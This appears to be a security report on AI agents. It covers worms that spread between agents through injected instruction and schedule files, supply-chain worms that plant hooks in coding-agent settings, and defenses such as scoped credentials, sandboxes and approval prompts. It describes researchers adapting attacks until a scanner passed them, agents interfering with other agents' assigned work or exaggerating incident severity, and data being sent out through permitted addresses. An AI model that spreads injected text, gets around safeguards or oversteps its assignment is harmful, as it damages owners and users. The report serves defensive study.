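A worm that can infect agents built on different software could spread further. Zhang and colleagues tested their worm on Hermes Agent, an independent framework. Hermes's built-in scanner blocked the original versions every time, so the researchers adapted them until they passed. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw. Hermes also gave the attack fewer chances to run because it loads a skill's full text only when needed.

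In a May 2026 study, Zha and Wang had a worm cross from one framework to another. They tested three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. They wrote software to search the frameworks' code for files that an agent can change and that later reach its model. It found 31, and 26 of these enter the model's context as if they were part of a user's request. The researchers report that models followed hostile text more often when it appeared there than when it appeared in the background instructions.

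One such file is a list of scheduled tasks. Some harnesses wake the agent at regular intervals to check this list, even when nobody has sent a message. If the list contains the attacker's text, the agent can post the attack in a shared chat while its owner is away. Another agent can then read the post, save a version of it, and post that version at its own next check.

The worm infected three agents in a row on each framework, and in a chain that crossed frameworks, without any human action after the first message. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attack to one that could run programs, which then acted on it. An owner who restricts one agent can therefore still be harmed through a more powerful agent that trusts its messages.

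The study shows that such chains are possible but gives little idea of how often they would succeed. Zha and Wang mark each stage as achieved or not, without saying how many tries it took. They tested only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models that are now well behind the best, and both complied every time.

Zha and Wang also propose a defense that breaks the sequence of writing, reading and acting. The harness tracks which files contain text from untrusted sources and won't load them while the agent can take risky actions. After an agent reads outside content, it also loses the ability to take those actions until something other than the model clears it. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the harness enforces these rules everywhere. They report that ordinary work continued. However, sending a message counts as a risky action, so under a strict reading of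 the rules, the shop's support agent could read a customer's email but not answer it without a separate check.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

By May 2026, real attackers had begun using agents' startup files in worms that spread through software packages. The first of these worms, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared on May 11 and compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, according to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*. They included the TanStack packages, whose compromise later led to the breach of GitHub. Expel links the worm to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

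Once a developer installed an infected package, the worm used any publishing credentials it stole to infect more packages. It also added hooks to the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so it would run again whenever the developer opened either program. Uninstalling the package would not have removed the hooks. VentureBeat reports that the worm also collected the agents' MCP settings, which can contain keys for other services.

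Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls the worm the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions. SC Media reports that the infected packages had more than 518 million downloads, a measure of the packages' popularity rather than the number of computers infected. OpenAI confirmed that the worm compromised two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material.

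TeamPCP then released the worm's code publicly and promoted a competition with a $1,000 prize for the biggest attack, according to an Ars Technica report republished by SoylentNews. A variant called Miasma appeared on June 1. iTnews' *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages* reports that it infected 96 versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat said the packages were for internal development and that it had found no effect on customers. Dr. Web's *Red Hat npm gehackt* describes a second wave that reached another 57 packages on June 3 and 4.

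ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* attributes Miasma to TeamPCP as well, but another group could have used the code once it was public. The attacker had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published the infected packages through the company's build system, so they carried valid certificates of origin. The worm also encrypted itself differently for each infection, so a scanner couldn't find new copies by searching for the hash of an old one.

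Miasma then reached Microsoft. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the worm used previously compromised credentials and that GitHub disabled 73 repositories. According to Dr. Web's *Miasma-Wurm*, the attacker had placed malicious code in one repository, and GitHub disabled all 73 in an automatic sweep that took 105 seconds, so Constantin's headline overstates the infection. Researchers had documented more than 113 infected repositories across the whole campaign.

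The malicious change to Microsoft's repository added five files. Downloading the repository was harmless, but the Miasma worm ran when a developer opened the folder in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or VS Code. For Cursor, the attacker instead wrote instructions that presented the worm as a necessary part of project setup. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven kinds of configuration file that Miasma used, including some for ordinary package managers.

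Unlike AgentWorm, these worms copied themselves with stolen publishing credentials, and these accounts contain no evidence that infected agents persuaded other agents to join in. AgentWorm's success rates therefore can't be used to predict how fast a worm like Miasma would spread. A model that resisted every injection would have blocked the instructions for Cursor but not the hooks. Matsuoka likewise distinguishes laboratory worms from uncontrolled spread on the internet. In public evidence up to August 5, 2026, he found no case of the full attack he analyzes, in which dormant instructions cause many agents to do damage together.

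Dr. Web advises disconnecting an infected computer and removing unfamiliar hooks before replacing any credentials, because Miasma deletes the user's home folder if it detects that someone has revoked a decoy token it planted. The victim should then replace the real credentials from a clean device. If the hooks remained, the worm could steal the new credentials the next time the developer opened the agent.

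## Permissions limited to the task

Malware that steals an agent's credentials can do only what those credentials allow. If a stolen token opened only one customer's record for five minutes, the thief would gain very little. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs. With ordinary software, they can usually decide that access once, because the program always does the same job. An agent's job changes with every request, so its access should ideally change too.

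### How a task gets its own credential

OpenAI recommends a chain of steps for this in its guide for security chiefs. At the shop, the chain could work as follows when a customer writes to ask about a late parcel:

1. The shop gives the support agent its own identity, separate from any employee's account. Its logs then show which lookups the agent made, and the shop can suspend the agent without locking out a person.
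2. The shop's ticket system, which is ordinary software, checks who sent the email and creates a task token. This is a signed record that names the agent, the customer and the purpose of the task.
3. When the agent needs the order, the harness presents the task token to a credential service. The service exchanges it for a credential that works only at the order database, only for reading, only for this customer and only for a few minutes. The harness keeps this credential out of the model's context, so hostile text can't get the model to repeat it.
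4. The database checks the credential before it returns anything. It takes the customer's number from the credential and ignores any number in the model's request.

The shop could easily get the last step wrong by letting the database accept the customer number from the model. A hostile email could then supply someone else's number, and the database would become a confused deputy.

Sometimes a task turns out to need more access, such as when the parcel is lost and the customer wants a refund. OpenAI advises companies to pause the task at that point and require a new grant or approval.

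*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a software project called Cline that didn't separate permissions this way. Cline used an agent to sort incoming issues, and the agent shared credentials with the system that published new releases, even though sorting issues didn't require permission to publish. An attacker compromised the agent through prompt injection, which led to an unauthorized release of a tool with millions of users.

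### The support agent's new reach

With the new credential, a successful email can expose only one customer record through the database, rather than 50,000. If 2.5% of hostile emails succeed, about the rate for the best models, the expected loss through the database falls from 1,250 records per hostile email (0.025 × 50,000) to 0.025. To match that reduction by improving the model alone, its developer would have to lower the success rate to one in two million.

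But if the forgotten cloud key is still on the agent's machine, the agent can reach almost as much data as before, because the database's new limit doesn't apply to the backups. To keep one email from exposing more than one customer, the shop also has to remove the key and restrict the agent to the current conversation in the mailbox.

Short-lived credentials also slow data theft by malicious code on the agent's machine. Suppose the agent answers 400 different customers a day. The code could use each credential as it arrives and copy up to 400 records a day, or 0.8% of the database. Copying everything would take at least 125 days, whereas a script with the original access needed only minutes. The shop would have much longer to notice the theft, though it might still miss it.

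### Sender-constrained tokens and policy engines

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. That is why the attacker who stole Drift's tokens could use them from another computer. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the rightful program keeps.

The internet standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For each request, the program uses its private key to sign a short proof that includes the time, the type of request, the web address and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the proof matches the key linked to the token and that nobody has used it before. A thief with only the token can't produce a valid proof.

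DPoP protects against theft of the token alone, so it helps less if the company stores the key next to the token, where a thief can copy both. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who has compromised the agent itself, because the harness would sign the malicious requests. The service therefore still has to check what each request would do.

A service can make that check itself or delegate it to a policy engine, a separate program that applies a company's access rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used one. The database would send OPA the verified contents of the credential and the requested action, and OPA would return a decision. A company can then keep its rules in one place instead of rewriting them in every service. If OPA does not respond, the service should refuse the request.

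### Measuring compromise and harm separately

Most tests of agent security report a single attack success rate. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) points out that this rate combines two events, the model asking for something outside its task and a service carrying it out. A low rate could mean that the model resisted the attacks or that the service refused the requests.

Let q be the model's request, t the task, I the set of requests the task authorizes, and p the access policy. Then:

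C(q, t) = 1 if q is outside I, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) × 1 if the service executes q under policy p, and C(q, t) × 0 if it doesn't

C records compromise and H records harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize report.txt, and the file contains an instruction to delete it. If the model requests the deletion, C is 1. H is also 1 if the file service deletes the file, but 0 if the service blocks the request. An access policy can change H without making the model harder to fool.

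Comparing policies is tricky because a model doesn't make the same choice every time. If the agent ran afresh under each policy, it might request a deletion in one run and a harmless read in another, and the second policy would look safer by luck. Hagverdiyev avoided this with "paired replay". The model chose once, and the test program submitted the identical request under four policies, resetting the files and accounts each time:

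- A broad bearer token named the task but put no limit on actions or resources.
- A scoped token listed the actions and resources that the task allowed.
- A third policy added DPoP to the scoped token.
- A fourth sent the same limits to OPA for a decision.

The experiment used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. It ran five small models locally, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tried every attack on them ten times.

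| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed, as a share of valid decisions | Executed under any scoped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |
| All five | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 0 |

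The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the services executed 1,649 of them under the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as naming a calendar that didn't exist. Counting them as blocked by the scoped policies would have exaggerated the policies' benefit.

The zeros are unsurprising because they follow almost directly from the definitions. C counts requests outside the authorized set, and a scoped policy refuses exactly those requests, so H must be zero if the software works. Hagverdiyev acknowledges this. The experiment does show how often a broad token would have let a confused model do damage. It also shows that the limits didn't block permitted work, since the services refused none of the 2,463 permitted tool requests.

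Models also coped fairly well with refusals. With the plain scoped token, they took a safe next step after 1,766 of the 2,054 refusals (86%). But a "safe next step" could mean doing nothing, and Hagverdiyev didn't score the final answers, so we don't know how many tasks the agents completed.

DPoP and OPA added no protection in this comparison because none of the 128 scenarios involved a stolen token and all three scoped policies had the same limits. In separate checks, the DPoP setup correctly handled all eight cases, including a stolen token and a reused proof. Requests through OPA took 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for the broad token. These times are from one local computer, but the delay is small compared with the time a model usually takes to respond.

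A smaller test used six tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one. The agent completed only five runs with the broad token and six with the scoped one, so the test is weak evidence of how scoped permissions affect a capable agent.

With stronger models, the policy may have far fewer actions to block. Hagverdiyev also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and neither left its task in a combined 487 valid decisions under attack. But the attacks were simple, and more persistent attackers have compromised every frontier model. For an owner using such a model, scoped permissions mainly protect against rare failures and stolen credentials.

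### Who writes the scope

Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions for each scenario by hand, which a company can't do for every request its agents receive. For repetitive work, it could instead write one template per type of task. The shop's template for delivery questions would let the agent read one order, and its refund template would let the agent make one payment up to the order's price. But a general assistant gets requests that no template covers.

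People's requests are often too vague to determine what an agent should be permitted to do. Hagverdiyev describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from a written request. It could authorize 71 of 100 tasks as originally phrased, and needed the user's help with the other 29. After the researchers made the wording more precise, it could authorize all 100.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy. Each rule specifies a tool and the inputs it may receive. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none.

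Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email asks. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the policy model proposes adding tools that read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that user. The agent then reads a hostile message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and this message might lead the policy model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

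Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old policy forbade. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If it finds one, the change requires approval, even if the new policy also removes other permissions. Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, even if an attacker misleads the policy model.

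In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools that closely resembled tools the task needed. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates required approval.

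However, these headline results don't test Progent's guarantee, because the researchers simulated a careless user by having the system approve every expansion automatically. The low attack rates therefore show that GPT-4o writes good policies, even after reading hostile text. The first policy alone, which the model wrote before seeing any outside content, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

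*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized Progent in March for depending on correct, complete policies and for letting hostile tool results loosen them. Progent's May revision addresses the second problem by requiring approval to expand permissions, but it still depends on the policies being correct and complete. In the example with Alice's email, the legitimate and malicious expansions both come from messages in the inbox, and someone still has to tell them apart.

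Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless. The shop's support agent takes its requests from strangers, so a policy based on the text of an email could give an attacker whatever access they requested. The shop would do better to set the limits based on the ticket type and the customer's verified identity.

### Actions that are permitted but not assigned

Companies usually grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but they assign work by ticket and may reassign it hourly. Kanchi argues that no organization rewrites its access rules for every ticket, so least privilege for each task isn't achievable at scale.

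An agent commits a delegated-scope violation when it changes something by taking an action that the system permits but no one has assigned to it.

To see when agents do this, Kanchi put two copies of the same model on a simulated system for building software. Each copy had its own release to finish before a deadline and had permission to cancel the other's jobs. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere with each other. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for their reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's work, and whether the list stated the consequences.

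Each combination of model and condition was run for 52 episodes. No model interfered when the harness left interference off the list of options. When the agents were competing, interference was listed and its consequences were stated, GLM-5 interfered in 18 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. The agents had the tool and permission to interfere in every condition, so the way the harness presented the options made a large difference.

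Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes across two simulations. This result makes them look slightly better than they are, because 20 of the episodes didn't list the action, and the older models rarely interfered in that condition either. In their written reasoning, the newer models usually cited harm or fairness, and much less often that the work belonged to someone else.

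Kanchi then tested a program that read the assignment record and refused any action on another agent's work. Without the program, in a simulated queue of security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with another agent's work in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of those episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek. With the program in place, neither model succeeded in interfering, and the other agent missed no avoidable deadlines.

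This result weakens Kanchi's claim about scale. A company that records assignments in a form software can read can check each action against the record, much as a service checks a task token, without rewriting any role's permissions. This is harder when the assignment exists only in a conversation, or when two teams disagree about who owns something. Kanchi's experiment used deliberately clear assignments.

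The program couldn't stop an agent from misusing its own assignment. Some agents exaggerated the severity of their incident to take a shared slot from the other agent. This was rare, but in one episode it made the other agent miss its deadline, even though a second defense, a model that judged each action, had blocked all direct interference. Preventing this would require checking the reported severity against evidence the agent doesn't control.

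### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An agent can also use more of its permissions than the task requires. For instance, it might answer a question about tomorrow's meetings with a tool that searches the user's whole workspace, even though a calendar tool would be enough.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models use broader tools than a task needs. In each of 544 simulated tasks, the model had three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

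Errors made agents much more likely to switch to broader tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only five tasks, but chose one in 35 tasks after two narrow tools had failed. The researchers counted these choices as unnecessary whenever one narrow tool remained untried. Some seem forgivable, since many people would also give up after two failures. Still, an attacker who could make a narrow tool fail might push an agent toward a more powerful one.

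Telling the models to prefer narrow tools reduced their unnecessary use of broader ones, but less so once errors occurred. Training aimed at this problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably have this effect. Another Qwen model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after it learned to refuse harmful requests.

These findings are a reason to limit credentials, because an agent can't use a broad tool that its credential doesn't cover. They are more worrying for systems in which a model proposes the limits, because a model that chooses broad tools might also write broad policies. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

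### Allowed steps that add up to a forbidden result

A service that checks each request separately can approve every step of a process and still allow a result that nobody would have approved. In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent with a scoped token paid a legitimate bill twice. The token allowed the payment but did not record that the agent had already made it.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem with a calendar agent that could disclose only a limited amount of information in total. Running on Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each step passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose made no clear difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total kept the agent within the limit in every run and blocked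 none of 120 harmless runs. When the agent ran on Gemma-4, it never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

The shop could use the same method for refunds. The payment service would record the refunds made on each order and refuse any that would bring the total above the order's price. The service has to keep this record because a new credential contains no history of earlier refunds.

Some violations don't appear in any single run. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose that, with the same free times, the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless alone, but comparing them shows that the choice depends on why the user is busy, which the assistant was supposed to keep private.

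The researchers prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time can't catch this without false alarms. Their rule requires any two runs with the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. A single run can't break this rule, so a monitor that sees only one run and never flags a compliant one can't flag anything, even if it uses a more capable model.

They also showed the scheduling example to nine language models, one action at a time. Eight approved it in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

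An owner can often avoid the problem by limiting what the agent reads. If the calendar returns only free and busy times, the assistant can't reveal why the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues mention this solution but note that the assistant then can't use the hidden information to help the user either. It wouldn't know, for example, that the user could easily move a lunch. It is also unclear how often good models leak information this way, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in any of 80 test runs.

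### The state of the standards

Companies can build most of this with existing standards. OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access to an account, supports short-lived tokens with restricted permissions. DPoP has been an internet standard specification since September 2023. But there is no settled way yet for different companies' agents, tools and services to identify an agent and its task to one another.

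MCP's authorization specification covers only part of this. According to Hagverdiyev, the November 2025 version follows OAuth for servers reached over the web and emphasizes checking which service a token is for. This should stop a token for the parcel company's server from working at the accounting service. But a token for the right service can still allow far more than the task needs, so the server's developer has to add finer limits. Local servers need separate restrictions.

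The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, had no finished standard for agent authorization in August 2026. OpenAI's guide cites a draft on the subject by Kasselman and colleagues, but notes that it is an unfinished individual submission. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF may never adopt it.

NIST began its own project in February with a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the agency wants to build on existing standards such as OAuth. NIST also asked whether access rules for agents should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In September, NIST (2026) finalized more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

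After receiving more than 600 responses to the concept paper, NIST published ten principles on October 27 in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Organizations should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, which is the distinction between H and C in Hagverdiyev's formulas.

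NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to demonstrate them in business and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide.

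## Sandboxes, network limits, approval and shutting an agent off

Narrow credentials limit what a compromised agent can do on other systems, but not what a program can do on the agent's own machine or where the agent can send data it has already read. Owners use sandboxes, network filters and approval by a person to limit those. If an attack gets past all of these and somebody notices, the owner can still shut the agent off and revoke its access.

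### Isolating files and processes

In a sandbox, the operating system checks what a program tries to do and refuses anything outside set limits. The shop could let its support agent's code read only one folder of attachments and write only to one folder of spreadsheets. A script that tried to read the forgotten cloud key would get an error, whether the script came from a malicious skill or the model wrote it after reading a hostile email.

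Many sandboxes are containers, which give a program its own set of files but share the computer's operating system. A virtual machine separates the program further by running a second operating system. Some coding agents have a lighter sandbox built in. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation describes the one in Claude Code, which uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

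A sandbox protects only against programs that run inside it. An MCP server running outside the sandbox keeps all the user's file permissions. A sandbox also can't determine whether a permitted action is appropriate, so the shop's database still has to check the agent's credential.

Isolation can also slow an agent down and take work to set up. According to *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox for Linux, a container typically takes hundreds of milliseconds to start, and an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If an agent ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new container that took 0.3 seconds to start, the starts would take nine seconds of every minute. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

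### AgentWorm against written rules, command limits and a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses against AgentWorm, their worm for OpenClaw agents. They used four of their five models and all nine combinations of route and payload. They ran five trials of each defense for every model and combination, or 180 trials per defense. Without any defense, the worm had succeeded in 65% of trials on these four models.

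The cheapest defense is to add security rules to the agent's own instruction files. The researchers took three sets of rules from what OpenClaw users recommend to each other, each set adding to the one before:

- General caution, such as asking before sending anything outside, reduced the worm's success rate to 55%.
- A rule that web pages and other people's messages are data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%.
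- A rule against changing its own configuration because a message, web page or skill asked for it reduced it to 37%.

The rules failed mainly because the worm's text was in the same file. The model gave the rules and the worm's text equal authority and tended to follow the worm's text, which set out specific steps. Attacks through skills succeeded more often with the second set of rules (75%) than with the first (65%), but with 60 trials each, that difference could be due to chance.

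The researchers then tested two controls that come with OpenClaw and don't depend on the model's judgment. One restricts the agent to a few read-only commands or disables the command shell. The other runs the agent's tools in a container.

| Defense | Worm's text saved in AGENTS.md | Payload ran | Attack passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
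| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% in the last column for command restrictions is misleading because the agent edits AGENTS.md with a separate file tool, so the worm could still save its text and spread. Most agents carried the worm without running its payload, which could still run if an owner later relaxed the restrictions.

Even the 0% for payloads may not hold for every version of the worm. Zhang and colleagues first describe one payload as fetching the attacker's instructions without the command shell, which would bypass these restrictions. But in the defense tests, that payload used a shell program, so the restrictions blocked it.

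The sandbox stopped the worm because the agent could change only a temporary copy of AGENTS.md, which disappeared at the end of the session. Zero successes in 180 trials would, on their own, still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%. The sandbox's design is stronger evidence because it keeps changes from reaching the real file, whatever the model decides. This protection lasts as long as the attacker can't break out of the container and the owner doesn't give the agent write access to the real file.

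The sandbox also discards changes the owner wants to keep, such as a useful new rule, unless someone copies them out. The researchers checked for spread in a new chat, so their result may not apply to an agent that repeats a hostile message in the same chat where it read it.

### What published OpenClaw settings show

To see whether people use these controls, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that GitHub's public search listed on April 27, 2026. They found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 files remained after they removed duplicates and those their software couldn't read. Of these, 36 were backups of users' own settings, 14 came from active deployments, and most of the rest were templates.

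None of the 82 files enabled the sandbox, and the only three that restricted commands were templates. Fifty-one required a login from anyone connecting to the agent, including 29 of the 36 backups. A login keeps strangers from operating the agent, but it doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives in a message the agent already has permission to read.

The survey is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' statement that no operator uses the sandbox. It covers 14 active deployments, while OpenClaw has about 40,000 active agents. Even if those 14 were a random sample, up to 23% of all deployments could have the sandbox on. For the 36 backups, the equivalent upper limit is about 10%. The backups aren't a random sample either, because people who publish their settings may be less careful than those who don't.

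The configuration files also may not show protection that an owner set up elsewhere. For instance, someone might run OpenClaw in a separate virtual machine. That would protect the rest of the computer, but the worm could still change the agent's own AGENTS.md.

The survey shows that some owners thought about security enough to require a login but still left the sandbox off. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning it on by default. That seems sensible, since owners who need more access could still turn it off.

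### How far an attack travels after it succeeds

An attack that only changes one answer is easier to clean up than one that gets into the computer the agent runs on. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a five-level scale of blast radius for data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running code.

Researchers tested four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie Code and Google's conversational agent for BigQuery). They ran 150 hijacking attacks on each open-source system, trying to make the agent break its security policy. Some attacks hid code in a database field, and others used a long series of harmless requests to make the agent lose track of its rules. The researchers rated each attack by the farthest point its effects reached.

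| Level | How far the effects reach | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 76.0% | 59.3% | 70.0% |
| 1 | The current response only | 6.7% | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| 2 | Later turns in the session, through the agent's plan or memory | 8.0% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| 3 | The container or sandbox where the agent runs | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0% | 3.7% |

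DB-GPT had the highest share of successful attacks, but none reached the host computer. It runs code in a Docker container, which 17 attacks got into. The other three systems had no attacks at level 3 but 25 at level 4, probably because they had no container to stop an attack at level 3. Some level 4 attacks created scheduled tasks that kept repeating the attacker's action.

The four systems differ in more than their sandboxes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the container's effect. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which meant many attacks could not work. Its 76.0% at level 0 is therefore weak evidence about its security.

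In DB-GPT, 41% of the hijacking attacks succeeded with DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 21% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. A better model can therefore make successful attacks rarer, whereas a container limits how far an attack can get once it succeeds.

The scale measures how far an attack gets, not how much damage it does. An attack that made the shop's agent reveal all 50,000 customer records in one answer could rate only level 1, while one that left a harmless file on the host computer would rate level 4. An owner therefore also has to ask what data the agent can read at each level.

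Wang and colleagues could measure only whether attacks on the commercial systems succeeded, because they couldn't see what happened inside those systems. In May 2026, one of 150 hijacking attacks against Databricks succeeded, as did 18 of 125 against BigQuery. When Databricks refused, it often cited the policy it was following.

Both did much worse when an attacker planted a false document that conflicted with the real data or policy. The user got a wrong answer in 80% to 88% of these attacks. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't need to reach anything outside it.

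### Limiting outgoing connections

A network filter lets an agent connect only to addresses on an approved list. With a filter, a script at the shop could still collect customer records, but it couldn't send them straight to an attacker's server. The filter would also stop a skill from downloading a second program from a site that isn't on the list.

File and network limits depend on each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent with open network access can send out any keys it can read. An agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

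The simplest network filter blocks everything, but most agents need to reach their model provider, and coding agents often need package registries and documentation sites too. The owner has to decide whether to allow each new address, and a blocked address may stop the agent halfway through a task.

*Sandlock* suggests splitting a task into stages with different limits. A coding agent may need the network to install packages, but not to run the tests that follow. The paper recommends blocking network access in the stage that reads untrusted content, and keeping that content out of any stage with network access. The shop could check customers' attachments in a stage without network access and pass on only a result such as "safe" or "unsafe". If it passed on the full text, hostile instructions could reach the connected stage.

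The filter itself can also fail, as OpenAI's did before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Data that leaves through a permitted address

A network filter that allows an address usually allows everything anyone can do there. This matters most for large online services, where an attacker can open an account too.

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace showed in a laboratory test how an attacker could misuse the one address that Claude Code must be able to reach. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already broken into a developer's machine and stolen the Claude credentials stored there. They then used a storage feature of Anthropic's platform to leave jobs for Claude Code and collect its results.

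The agent explored a simulated company network and found a password. It used the password to download a 1-gigabyte file and upload it to Anthropic's file storage, where the attacker could retrieve it. All the traffic between the attacker and the agent went through the address that Claude Code normally uses to reach its model, so blocking that address would have disabled the agent for everyone.

The test didn't exploit a flaw in Anthropic's platform, and Darktrace had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. Darktrace tested only one platform and sells products that detect unusual behavior, so the result also helps its business. But the basic problem could affect any provider that stores files at the same address as its model.

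Limits on credentials would have helped. A standard API key gave access to the storage feature that carried the jobs, but OAuth credentials did not. Darktrace recommends OAuth where possible, and otherwise short-lived keys with few permissions. An attacker could still take over an OAuth session, though Darktrace considers that harder.

Other demonstrations didn't require stolen credentials. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows hidden instructions leading Anthropic's general-purpose agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described a similar attack in 2025.

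A stricter filter could block uploads to accounts that don't belong to the company. That should keep data out of an attacker's account, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Darktrace's attack, which used the victim's own credentials. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures that included data leaving through permitted paths.

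### How often people notice a dangerous request

An owner can require a person to approve certain actions before the agent carries them out. This can stop a harmful action that the sandbox and network filter both allow, such as a refund to the wrong customer. It works only if the person reads the request and understands it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

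Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline within a session suggests that frequent prompts make people pay less attention.

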